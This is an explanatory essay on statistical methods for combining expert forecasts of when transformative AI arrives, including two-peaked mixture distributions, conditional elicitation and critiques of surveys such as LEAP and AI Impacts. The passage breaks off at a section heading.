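# Combining expert forecasts of when transformative AI arrives when opinion has two peaks

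## Forecasts of transformative AI and why they may have two peaks

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world on the scale of the industrial revolution. Governments, investors and safety researchers would plan differently for its arrival in 2030 than in 2060, so many people have tried to estimate the date. Nobody can derive it from theory, so most estimates rest on expert judgement. A planner who wants a single forecast has to combine the judgements of many experts.

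Expert forecasts of transformative AI are fairly easy to combine when the experts share a view of the technology and differ by a few years. Combining them is harder when the experts reason from rival accounts of how transformative AI will come about. Some expect current methods to produce it within a few years. Others think the field lacks an idea that may take decades to find and develop. Their forecasts can then cluster around two dates, and the average can fall in years that hardly anyone thinks likely. Nuclear engineers, seismologists and climate scientists have for decades worked with experts who hold rival models, and some of their methods apply here.

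### Forecast distributions

A single date leaves out most of what a forecaster believes. A forecast distribution gives the probability of arrival in each year. Here is a small invented one:

| Year | Probability of arrival in that year | Cumulative probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2027 | 10% | 10% |
| 2028 | 30% | 40% |
| 2029 | 20% | 60% |
| 2030 | 15% | 75% |
| 2031 | 10% | 85% |
| 2032 | 5% | 90% |
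| 2033 | 5% | 95% |
| 2034 | 5% | 100% |

The middle column is the density, the probability per year. On a smooth graph, the density is the height of the curve, and the area under the curve between two dates is the probability of arrival between them. Cumulative probability is the chance that transformative AI has arrived by the end of a given year. The peak, or mode, is 2028, which has more probability than the years on either side. The median is 2029, the year in which the cumulative probability passes 50%. The mean, the average of all the years weighted by their probabilities, is about 2029.5.

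The peak, median and mean are close together here, but a long tail affects them differently. If the forecaster spreads the last 5% evenly over the hundred years from 2034, the peak and median don't change and the mean moves to about 2032.

Real forecasts do have long tails. Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, reproduces Daniel Kokotajlo's distribution at the time for the arrival of AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo is a co-author of *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very fast progress. His distribution peaked in 2028 but gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. Its median was 2030, and its middle 80% ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. Ord objects to the median because most people would hear "four years" as "three to five years", when Kokotajlo also saw a 10% chance of waiting more than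 25 years.

### Which event

Two forecasters can give different dates because they are forecasting different events. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the most common target and the most loosely defined. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation RAND, treats AGI as a family of related concepts. Its working definition is a system that matches or beats people at most economically valuable work, across many fields. The forecasting platform Metaculus uses a four-part test instead. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts by 80,000 Hours, finds that test too strict because it includes robotic skills, where progress lags, and too lax because it leaves out long projects and new scientific insight. A system could therefore pass the test and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

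Most experts expect the full automation of labour to come much later than machines that outperform humans at every task. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues asked thousands of AI researchers about both, and the median answers, as Sarma and colleagues report them, were 2116 for full automation and 2047 for the machines. The dates are outdated, since the researchers gave them before most of the recent progress, but the 69-year gap between them is still informative. Part of it may be the time an economy takes to hand jobs over to machines that can already do them. 80,000 Hours points out that occupations are bundles of tasks, so respondents may have imagined that a few jobs, such as the priesthood, would stay human, or may not have thought the questions through.

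The "superhuman AI researcher" is a narrower milestone and will probably come sooner. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, place it roughly at the point where a company would rather lose all its human researchers than swap its AIs for the best human team in the world. The same group, the AI Futures Project, also defines an earlier milestone and a later one. The earlier one is the "automated coder", which Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, say is reached when the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The later one is "top-expert-dominating AI", which is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. None of these is transformative AI as defined above, though any of them might quickly lead to it. Some people who talk about timelines mean other events. Mowshowitz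 (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, lists several, including the first effects on the physical world and the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome.

A vaguely worded question can therefore produce two clusters of dates even when respondents agree, if half of them are thinking of a capable machine and half of a transformed economy. Better wording removes that kind of split, but some real disagreement remains. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

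### Why beliefs split by path

What remains is largely a dispute about the path, meaning one account of how transformative AI comes about, with its own distribution of dates.

On the fast path, current methods are enough to reach transformative AI. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reviews a March 2025 forecast that four drivers of progress would keep working through 2028: initial training on large amounts of data, reinforcement learning, more computation per question, and software that lets models act as agents. All four have kept working so far, and Todd's numbers for what they would achieve by the end of 2026 proved too low.

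The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2026) points out in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI already speeds up AI research. The independent evaluator METR spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that the company was progressing on well-scoped tasks twice as fast as a year before, mostly because of AI. Patel treats mathematics as a preview of what will happen in AI research. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 they solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours, largely through persistence and skill at connecting ideas from neighbouring fields. Patel thinks AI research rewards these strengths even more than mathematics does, because a laboratory can use a recipe that trains better models without knowing why it works. If AI takes over the research, a feedback loop starts in which better AI gets more out of the same chips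 and so produces better AI. Patel expects systems at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030.

On the slow path, that loop never starts or stops early. Current methods might stall because they lack some ability that more training does not supply. Patel quotes Ord's observation that there is very little evidence so far of AI asking powerful questions or opening new fields of mathematics, and replies that AI solved the Millennium problem without doing either. That reply is fair for well-scoped problems, but weaker if the missing piece of AI is itself a new field.

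Growth in computing power might also slow before AI can do AI research, because money, electricity and chip factories are finite. A developer who multiplies computing power by four every year gets a thousandfold increase in five years, but at a factor of 1.5 the same increase takes seventeen. If growth slows that early, the chance of transformative AI arriving in any one year drops, and progress depends on new ideas.

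But a stall does not create a second peak by itself. Suppose that researchers have the same small chance every year of finding the missing idea, and that the idea works at once. The slow path's distribution is then highest at the start and declines from there, so it only adds a long tail to the fast path's. A second peak appears only if arrival is less likely soon after the stall than later. The usual reason is that several slow steps must happen in sequence: somebody has the idea, others notice it, and an industry builds the hardware and software around it. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, dates from 2017, and the models of 2026 followed nine years of growing investment. Someone who expects the next idea to be hard to find and to need a similar build-up will expect the slow path's arrival dates to cluster some decades away.

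To combine the paths, a forecaster gives each a probability and adds up their distributions in those proportions. If *p* is the probability of the fast path, the density in year *t* is

*f*(*t*) = *p* × *f*<sub>fast</sub>(*t*) + (1 − *p*) × *f*<sub>slow</sub>(*t*).

This is a mixture distribution. It is bimodal, meaning it has two peaks with a trough between them, when the two distributions it combines are narrow enough and far enough apart.

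The same mixture can come from two different states of opinion. In one, half the experts are sure of the fast path and half are sure of the slow one, so each expert's distribution has a single peak. In the other, every expert gives the two paths even odds, so each distribution has two peaks. The average is the same in both cases. But the two camps disagree, so an argument or new evidence could show one of them to be wrong, whereas the undecided experts already agree and are all waiting for the same news. Mowshowitz, for example, plans for both outcomes. He puts the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and rejects both plans that need more time than that and plans that fail if the crucial events come later.

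### The spread late in 2026

On 27 November 2026 Patel published a conversation between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind with a reputation for longer timelines. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) summarises their main disagreement as being over the chance of an intelligence explosion that yields AIs "more competent than any human expert before 2029". Kokotajlo put it above 50% and Erdil at around 20%. In the conversation itself, Erdil gave a 10–20% chance of a "software-only singularity" over the next three years. This is the feedback loop described above, running on a fixed stock of chips and delivering something like ten years of progress in six months. Kokotajlo thought it slightly more likely than not that AI research would be fully automated in 2027, much as Lifland and colleagues had forecast earlier that month. Erdil's median for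 "full automation", a term Patel does not define in the summary, was 2040.

Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree mostly about how much weight the fast path deserves. Kokotajlo expects AI's present limitations, such as needing far more data than a person, to go away once AI does the research. If he is right, much of the slow path disappears, because AI would find the missing idea on the fast path's schedule. Erdil thinks there isn't enough evidence for such a strong feedback loop.

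Erdil's figures don't imply two peaks, even if we assume that the 20% and the 2040 median refer to the same event. On that assumption, the probability would run at over 9% a year until 2029 and under 3% a year from then to 2040. That is a steep drop, but the figures don't show the density rising again later, and a single early peak with a long tail would fit them just as well.

Experts can disagree widely without their combined forecast having two peaks. Forethought reproduces three distributions from 2023, by Kokotajlo, Erdil and the researcher Ajeya Cotra, for the year in which AI could replace 99% of current fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but all three curves had the same lopsided shape, stretched by different amounts, and they overlapped a good deal. Averaging curves that overlap this much removes the dip between their peaks. For example, if two experts' distributions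 are normal (bell curves), centred on 2032 and 2040, each with a standard deviation of 5 years, their average has one peak, at 2036. With equal weights and equal standard deviations, the average of two bell curves has two peaks only when their centres are more than two standard deviations apart, which here means more than ten years.

### The two-path example

To make the methods easier to compare, the following sections use the same invented forecast. Half of its probability is for a fast path, with arrival dates normally distributed around 2032 and a standard deviation of 2 years. The other half is for a slow path, with arrival dates normally distributed around 2062 and a standard deviation of 8 years.

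| Year | What it is | Density | Cumulative probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2032 | First peak | about 10% a year | 25% |
| 2038 | Median | about 0.14% a year | 50% |
| 2047 | Mean | about 0.43% a year | 52% |
| 2062 | Second peak | about 2.5% a year | 75% |

The second peak is lower than the first only because the slow path spreads its half of the probability over more years. The median falls in the trough between the peaks, where the four years from 2036 to 2040 hold about 1.3% of the probability in total, compared with a large share in the five years centred on 2032. The mean is not a much better summary of the forecast.

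Suppose the two peaks in the example come from two camps of experts. An expert who is sure of the fast path gives 2038 a density of about 0.2% a year, and one who is sure of the slow path gives it about 0.06%. The median of their combined forecast is 2038, even though both would call arrival in that year very unlikely.

Ord's own median for transformative AI is also 2038. His forecast in the Forethought essay has a single broad peak, with the middle 80% running from 3 to 100 years away, so the late 2030s are a plausible time for arrival. Someone who hears only "2038" can't tell which of the two forecasts it came from.

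## Asking experts about each path separately

An interviewer can find out what lies behind a median such as 2038 by asking the expert about the paths before asking about dates. This procedure, conditional elicitation, has four steps:

1. Define a set of paths of which exactly one will turn out to be true.
2. Ask the expert for the probability of each path. The probabilities have to add up to 100%.
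3. For each path, ask the expert to suppose that it is the true one and to give a distribution of dates, usually as the years by which arrival would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely.
4. Multiply each path's cumulative probability by the probability of the path, and add up the results.

The last step builds the same kind of mixture as before, for any number of paths. It applies the law of total probability, which for path probabilities *p*<sub>1</sub>, *p*<sub>2</sub>, … and cumulative probabilities *F*<sub>1</sub>(*t*), *F*<sub>2</sub>(*t*), … gives

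*F*(*t*) = *p*<sub>1</sub>*F*<sub>1</sub>(*t*) + *p*<sub>2</sub>*F*<sub>2</sub>(*t*) + …

In the two-path example, arrival by 2050 is practically certain on the fast path and about 7% likely on the slow one. The overall probability is 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 7%, or about 53%.

The separate answers also show what two experts disagree about. If they give the same dates for each path and differ only on which path is more likely, they can stop arguing about dates. Seismologists combine many such questions in logic trees.

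The paths are hard to define. Suppose the choice is between "scaling current methods" and "a new idea". An expert who, like Kokotajlo, expects AI built with current methods to find any missing idea could assign that outcome to either path, so two experts with identical beliefs might report very different probabilities. The interviewer needs a rule, for instance that an idea counts towards "scaling current methods" if AI did most of the research behind it.

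The paths also have to cover every outcome, including no arrival at all, or none this century. An expert who can't answer "never" has to leave that possibility out or invent a distant date for it. Even a small probability of no arrival can move the median a lot when opinion has two peaks. Suppose the forecaster in the two-path example moves 10% to "not this century" and takes it equally from both paths. The fast path then has 45%, and the slow path doesn't add the other 5 points needed to reach the median until 2052. This 10-point change moves the median by 14 years because the median was in the trough between the peaks, where there is very little probability.

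It is also worth asking experts for an overall forecast. If it differs much from the one obtained by combining their forecasts for each path, they have made a mistake somewhere and can look for it.

### Two older examples

The US Environmental Protection Agency used a simple version of this procedure in a 2006 study of how many deaths cleaner air would prevent. Most of the evidence on fine particles (those under 2.5 micrometres across) came from studies that show a correlation with mortality. Interviewers asked twelve experts how likely it was that the particles cause deaths at all, and how much mortality would fall for a given reduction in particles if the link was causal.

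Ten of the twelve experts put the probability of a causal link at 90% or more. The other two put it at 70% and 35%. The expert at 35% gives cleaner air a 65% chance of preventing no deaths, so that expert's median for deaths prevented is zero, however large the effect might be if it is real. The mean is about a third of what the expert would expect if the link were causal. An official could not tell from either figure that this expert's main doubt was about causation. In a forecast of transformative AI, "never" is the equivalent of "no effect" here.

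Ajeya Cotra applied the same idea to transformative AI in 2020, in a draft report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy that became known as "biological anchors". Cotra estimated the computation needed to train a transformative model in six ways and gave each a weight. Three of the estimates started from a neural network about as powerful as the human brain and differed in how long a task the network must finish before it learns whether it did well. These got 20%, 30% and 15%, from short tasks to long ones. An estimate based on the size of the human genome got 10%, one based on the computation a brain performs while growing up got 5%, and one based on all of evolution got 10%. The remaining 10% was for the possibility that all six estimates were too low. A growing brain performs roughly 10<sup>24</sup> operations, while Cotra's figure for evolution was about 10<sup>41</sup>.

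Cotra turned computation into dates by forecasting the price of computing, how much developers would spend and how quickly better algorithms would reduce the computation needed. This gave a median arrival date of around 2050 for transformative AI and a probability of roughly 80% that it would arrive by 2100.

Two years later Cotra had moved the median to 2040. To convert computation into dates, Cotra had assumed that better algorithms would halve the necessary computation every two to three years. In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI, which tracks trends in the field, estimated that for language models the computation needed had halved about every eight months. Correcting an error like that makes the dates for all six routes earlier, so spreading the probability over them doesn't protect a forecaster against it, though it does protect against picking the wrong route.

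### Conditional forecasts of the economy

Cotra's probabilities were one person's judgement, but Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) put conditional questions to several groups in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 people working in AI companies or AI policy, 38 superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) and 401 members of the public. Respondents spent an average of eight hours on the survey. The researchers had invited 4,866 experts, so only a small minority took part, and they may not be representative. However, reweighting the economists by experience and region made little difference to most results.

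The paths were three scenarios for what AI would be able to do by the end of 2030, as cheaply and reliably as a person:

- **Slow.** AI is a capable assistant. It writes literature reviews as well as a good PhD student and can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day, but it rarely finds new solutions to difficult problems.
- **Moderate.** AI can do almost all freelance software jobs of up to five days. Robot taxis can go anywhere a human driver can.
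- **Rapid.** AI outdoes people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and cuts research that used to take years to months or days.

Respondents gave a probability for each scenario. They then forecast the economy taking everything into account, and again for each scenario, assuming it came true. The economists' average probabilities and median forecasts were as follows.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Everything considered |
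| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probability | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% | |
| Annual GDP growth, 2025–2030 | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% | 2.5% |
| Annual GDP growth, 2045–2050 | 2.0% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 2.5% |
| Adults in the labour force, 2030 | 61.5% | 60.7% | 59.3% | 61.0% |

These figures are fairly consistent. Weighting the three growth forecasts for 2025–2030 by the scenarios' probabilities gives just under 2.5%, which is also what the economists forecast directly.

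The gap between scenarios widens with time for some outcomes. The economists expected 55% of adults to be in the labour force by 2050 in the rapid scenario, against 59.2% in the slow one and 58.3% overall. They expected the richest tenth of households to hold 80% of wealth in the rapid scenario and 75% overall. The AI experts expected economic growth of 5.3% a year in 2045–2050 if progress was rapid. No group forecast growth close to the 30% a year that some writers on transformative AI have discussed.

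Most of these economists thought that AI could outdo people at most tasks by 2030 and still not have transformed the economy by 2050. They mentioned slow adoption, ageing populations and shortages of chips and energy. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may also have relied too heavily on the historical charts in the survey. Either way, paths that describe only what AI can do leave out part of the dispute, so an interviewer who defines transformative AI by its effect on the world should also ask how long the economy would take to change once the capabilities exist.

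Some of the probabilities already look out of date. In the slow scenario, AI rarely solves difficult problems in new ways by the end of 2030, but AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026. Opinion may have been changing while the survey was running. A second survey, in February and March 2026, asked a different sample about the same scenarios, and the median economist gave the rapid scenario a 20% probability, compared with 10% in the first survey.

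### How much of the spread comes from the paths

Separate questions make it possible to measure how much of the spread in a forecast comes from uncertainty about the path. The measure of spread is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. The law of total variance splits it in two:

total variance = average variance within the paths + variance of the paths' means.

In the two-path example, the standard deviations are 2 and 8 years, so the variances within the paths are 4 and 64, and their average is 34. The means are 2032 and 2062. Each is 15 years from the overall mean of 2047, so the variance between the paths is 15², or 225. The total variance is 259, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 16 years. Uncertainty about which path is true accounts for 87% of the variance, so learning which one is true would help a planner far more than narrowing down the dates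 within each path.

The same law can separate each person's uncertainty from disagreement between people. In the example, all of the 225 comes from disagreement if the experts form two camps, but it all comes from shared uncertainty if every expert gives the paths even odds.

Karger and colleagues divided the variance in both ways. These are the shares for the economists' forecasts of GDP growth in 2025–2030:

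| | Uncertainty within each forecaster | Disagreement between forecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Within scenarios | 78.7% | 16.1% |
| Between scenarios | 4.9% | 0.3% |

Most of the spread comes from the economists' own uncertainty about growth in a given scenario. Disagreement about how the economy would respond to a given level of AI accounts for 16.1% of the spread, and disagreement about how likely rapid progress is accounts for only 0.3%. The pattern is similar for other outcomes, such as labour-force participation in 2050, where the two figures are 39.7% and 0.2%. The researchers contrast this with the economist Tom Cunningham's 2025 argument that people disagree about the economic future because they disagree about AI.

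The result is probably right in direction, but the gap may be smaller than it looks. Two economists who both assume "rapid" progress may be imagining AI with different capabilities, and the calculation counts the resulting difference as a dispute about economics. It also merges the slow and moderate scenarios, so disagreement over which of those two is coming is counted the same way. The merging should matter little for growth, since the medians for the two scenarios are only 0.6 points apart.

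The merger was necessary because respondents gave a full range of outcomes only for the rapid scenario and for the economy overall. The researchers had to work out the rest by subtraction, and for some respondents this produced a negative variance, which is impossible. Either these respondents had given an overall range too narrow for their answers about the rapid scenario, or the fitted curves had distorted what they meant. The researchers dropped these cases. The share dropped was 11–21% for economists according to the main text, but 6–16% for economists and up to 42% for the public according to the appendix. A survey of arrival dates could avoid the problem by asking for a range on every path.

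The finding about growth also shouldn't be applied to arrival dates. The scenarios account for only 5% of the variance in growth because economists expect growth to be much the same in all of them. Arrival dates, however, can differ by 30 years between paths. Two people who expect 2032 and 2062 disagree about the pace of progress almost by definition.

### Dates from a standing panel

The early 2026 survey that repeated the three scenarios was a wave of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute has run since June 2025 and plans to continue for three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its design. Every month, forecasting questions go to 339 computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers, as well as to superforecasters and members of the public. For most quantities, panelists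 give a median and the two quartiles, and explain their reasoning in writing.

Across the questions in the first three waves that let panelists express uncertainty, 49% of the variation was within experts and 51% was between them. A typical expert's own standard deviation is therefore about 70% of the standard deviation of the whole panel's combined forecast, so anyone who consults a single expert will get too narrow a range. Disagreement between experts made up a much larger share of the variation than in the economists' growth forecasts, perhaps because forecasters of growth can all start from a long and steady record, and the spread of AI has no such record.

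One of the panel's widest disagreements was over whether AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. The median expert gave this a 60% chance, while a quarter of the experts said more than 81% and another quarter said less than 30%. AI did so the year after the survey. In October 2026, Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less.

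The panel's eighth wave, in April and May 2026, asked about AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercial system that beats nine out of ten professionals at nearly all the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A footnote gives a different definition, based on top human performance. The median expert gave an 80% probability that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If they do, the experts' median year was 2050, with quartiles of 2039 and 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

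The institute's heading gives 2050 as the median without mentioning the condition, but the 20% chance of no AGI this century has to go somewhere. Multiplying by 80% gives:

| Year | Probability of AGI by then, if it comes before 2100 | Overall probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The overall probability reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, since 0.8 × 62.5% = 50%. Linear interpolation between 2050 and 2065 puts that in 2057 or 2058, so 2050 is about seven years too early as the experts' median date.

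Even the corrected date is rough, because the 80% and the 2050 are medians over the panel and may come from different people. Three invented experts show the difficulty:

| Expert | AGI before 2100 | By 2050, if before 2100 | By 2050 overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 80% | 90% | 72% |
| B | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| C | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 50% |

Multiplying the medians in the first two columns gives 40%, but the median of the experts' own overall probabilities is 50%. Calculating each expert's overall probability before combining across experts avoids this mismatch. Averages, unlike medians, obey the law of total probability if each expert's forecast for a path is weighted by the probability that expert gave the path. Karger and colleagues weighted their respondents this way, so an expert who thinks the rapid scenario nearly impossible has little influence on the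 forecast of what would happen in it.

Medians over a panel can also hide a second peak. The overall figures above imply a fairly even 1–2% chance a year until 2065, with no sign of a trough. But each figure is a median answer, and a panel with one camp around 2032, another around 2070 and a few people in between could produce similar quartiles.

Recent events give some reason to think the panel's dates are too late. In the same wave, the median expert expected that by the end of 2026 AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a human expert up to 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR had already measured 3.1 hours.

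### Probabilities and shares

Conditional elicitation requires a probability for each path, and LEAP's first wave shows how easily a question can fail to get one. Panelists read slow, moderate and rapid scenarios, then forecast what percentage of the panel would choose each one at the end of 2030 as the best match for the state of AI. In the first release of their report, Murphy and colleagues wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario, but 23% was the share of panelists that the experts expected to choose it.

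*Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, published in December 2025 by the pseudonymous writer titotal, showed how far apart the two numbers can be. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress is 23% likely, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it if it doesn't. The expert's average expectation for the vote is then 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%, but the most likely result is 20%. The expert should report 36% if scored by squared error and 20% if scored by absolute error, though readers wanted to know the expert's 23% probability of rapid progress.

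Few panelists probably worked this out. The question ran to three and a half pages, mostly descriptions of the scenarios, and at least one superforecaster later admitted misreading it. Nobody can now tell which answers are shares and which are probabilities, so rewording the report could not fix the data. The institute did correct the wording, which now says that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario.

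The institute asked about the panel's vote because a vote has a definite result against which researchers can score the forecasts, while people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true. Ezra Karger, who worked on both surveys, also argued that a stubborn expert's forecast of colleagues' votes can be informative when the expert's own opinion isn't. titotal replied that researchers can't tell from the answer what an expert believes about AI and what the expert believes about the panel. An expert who says 50% may think rapid progress is as likely as not, or may think the panelists will vote at random.

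In the later economic survey, Karger and colleagues improved the question by asking for the probability that each scenario would be a panel's most common choice. The answer is a real probability, but of how a panel would vote rather than of the scenario happening. If the expert in the example believes rapid progress has a 23% chance and expects the panel to pick the wrong side one time in ten, the expert will answer 28%. The economists' 14% for the rapid scenario may be slightly too high for the same reason. Respondents had also just seen the shares predicted by an earlier expert panel, which put the moderate scenario at 47.9%. The economists' average for that scenario was 47.4%, though the similarity may be a coincidence.

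Yarrow Bouchard, who first noticed the mistake in the LEAP report, raised a separate objection in the comments on titotal's post. Even the slow scenario includes household robots that load dishwashers, which Bouchard thought very unlikely by 2030, and respondents had no slower option. Respondents were asked for the "best match", so the three scenarios cover every possibility, but a complete standstill counts as "slow". Respondents also have to decide for themselves how to classify a world in which AI proves famous theorems but can't load a dishwasher.

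titotal would ask experts directly how likely each scenario is, and then ask how likely the panel is to choose it, or what share of the panel would choose it if it came true. The direct answer supplies the path's probability, and the researchers can still score the others in 2030.

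## Inspecting the individual answers before combining them

Most surveys about the arrival of advanced AI collected a few dates or probabilities from each expert and did not ask about paths, so anyone checking whether opinion has two peaks has to look for them in those answers.

### How three dates hide two peaks

The usual question asks for the years by which arrival would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely. In 2026, an expert who held the two-path forecast would answer 2030, 2038 and 2069. Dividing the probability between two answers by the number of years between them gives the average density there (calculated from unrounded dates):

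| Period | Probability | Average density |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2026–2030 | 10% | 2.3% a year |
| 2030–2038 | 40% | 5.2% a year |
| 2038–2069 | 40% | 1.3% a year |

The averages rise once and then fall, as they would for a single peak with a long tail. The median is in the middle of the trough, so the average for the period on either side of it combines part of the trough with most of a peak.

Three dates occasionally reveal the trough. If the expert put 30% on the fast path instead of 50%, the answers would be 2031, 2057 and 2071, and the average densities over the periods ending at those dates would be about 2%, 1.5% and 3% a year. Averages that fall and then rise can't come from a distribution with one peak. But the dip is small and would vanish if the expert rounded 2057 to 2050.

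### What a fitted curve does to the answers

Researchers usually turn the three answers into a full distribution by fitting a curve to them. The common choice is the gamma distribution, whose density *x* years after the survey is

*f*(*x*) = *x*<sup>*k*−1</sup> *e*<sup>−*x*/*θ*</sup> / (Γ(*k*) *θ*<sup>*k*</sup>).

The shape *k* and the scale *θ* are the two numbers to fit, and the denominator only makes the probabilities add up to 100%. If *k* is above 1, the curve rises to a peak at (*k* − 1)*θ* years and then falls. Otherwise it falls from the start, so no values of *k* and *θ* produce two peaks.

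For the two-path example, the answers are about 4, 12 and 43 years from 2026. The gamma curve with the smallest squared errors has a shape of about 1.45 and a scale of about 11.5 years. It gives those dates cumulative probabilities of 14%, 46% and 95%, which looks like a tolerable fit to 10%, 50% and 90%. The densities are much further off:

| Year | Two-path example | Fitted gamma curve |
| --- | --- | --- |
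| 2032 | 10% a year | 4.4% a year |
| 2038 | 0.14% a year | 3.5% a year |
| 2062 | 2.5% a year | 0.7% a year |

The curve has one peak, in about 2031, and puts 14% of the probability between 2036 and 2040, where the expert put 1.3%.

A gamma curve also cannot represent an answer of "never", because its cumulative probability always approaches 100%. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018 and received 164 complete responses. Fifteen respondents gave at least one date more than 5,000 years away. The researchers took these dates to mean "never" and left them out of the curves, so the combined forecast describes only the people who thought the event would happen.

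### Questions that would show the trough

Two more dates are enough in the example. If the interviewer also asks for the years by which arrival is 25% and 75% likely, the expert answers 2032 and 2062:

| Period | Probability | Average density |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2026–2030 | 10% | 2.3% a year |
| 2030–2032 | 15% | 8.9% a year |
| 2032–2038 | 25% | 4.2% a year |
| 2038–2062 | 25% | 1.0% a year |
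| 2062–2069 | 15% | 2.2% a year |

The density now falls to 1.0% and rises again. Asking for the 40% and 60% years would show the trough even more clearly, because the expert would answer 2034 and 2055, leaving 20% of the probability for the 21 years between them.

An interviewer can also fix the years and ask for probabilities. The expert would give a 49%, 51% and 85% chance of arrival within 10, 20 and 40 years of 2026. These three answers show the trough, with only a 2% chance of arrival between 2036 and 2046, because two of the chosen years happened to fall inside it. An interviewer who doesn't know where the trough is should ask about more years. Fitting a gamma curve to the answers would hide the trough again, because a gamma curve has at most one peak.

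The simplest extra question is whether the expert expects a period when arrival is less likely than in the periods before and after it, and why. If an expert says yes and describes a stall followed by a slow build-up, that answer is better evidence of two peaks than any fitted curve.

### The Expert Survey on Progress in AI

The best-known answers of this kind come from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which the research group AI Impacts first ran in 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the October 2023 wave, which 2,778 researchers answered, 15% of those invited. All had recently published at one of six leading AI venues.

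AI Impacts said in its October 2025 *FAQ* that results from a 2024 wave of the survey were "coming soon", but it does not appear to have released them. In April 2026 Sarma and colleagues were still treating the 2023 wave as the latest large survey. The 2023 forecasts are out of date. Respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel 20 years before it could solve a long-standing problem in mathematics, but it has now solved such a problem. The survey is still useful for studying how experts answer such questions, because the individual answers are public.

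Some respondents forecast when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others forecast the same for every occupation. The researchers also asked half of the respondents for the number of years until the event would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely, and the other half for the probability that it would happen within a fixed number of years. The raw data published in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) give the following median answers.

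| Question | All tasks | All occupations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Years until 10% likely | 5 | 40 |
| Years until 50% likely | 20 | 70 |
| Years until 90% likely | 50 | 100 |
| Probability within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Probability within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Probability within 40 years | 50% | not asked |
| Probability within 50 years | not asked | 10% |

The median respondent who gave years put a 50% chance of "all tasks" at 20 years, while the median respondent who gave probabilities put it at 40. Grace and colleagues find the same ratio after fitting curves, with medians of 17 and 34 years. Respondents were assigned to the two groups at random, so the difference must come from the question. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, found the same effect in a 2019 survey, where timelines were 57% shorter among people who gave years than among people who gave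 probabilities. Nobody knows which form of the question gets closer to what people believe.

The choice between asking about tasks and asking about occupations matters more. Asking about tasks gives a published date of 2047, while asking about occupations gives 2116, even though occupations are bundles of tasks. This 69-year gap is not unusual, since the gap has exceeded 60 years in every published wave. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that in the first wave, the forecast for all occupations reached a 50% chance of automation only after 122 years.

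Sarma and colleagues write that the later date requires economic deployment as well as capability. The question's wording rules this out, because both versions told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption", though some may still have read it that way. The versions also differed in other ways. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Respondents in the occupations group first forecast when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then named a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about the hardest case just before answering could well have led them to give a later date. Grace and colleagues say they don't know what explains the gap.

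Adamczewski treats tasks and occupations as two framings of one question and combines the answers with equal weight. He does this for the practical reason that readers will remember a single number and tend to pick the earlier one. Of 20 articles he checked that cited the survey, seven reported at least one of the dates. Six gave only the date for tasks, and one gave both. A combined figure makes it harder for readers to pick the date they prefer. But analysts should look for peaks before combining the answers, because otherwise they could mistake two peaks produced by the framings for two theories of AI.

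### How much the curve matters

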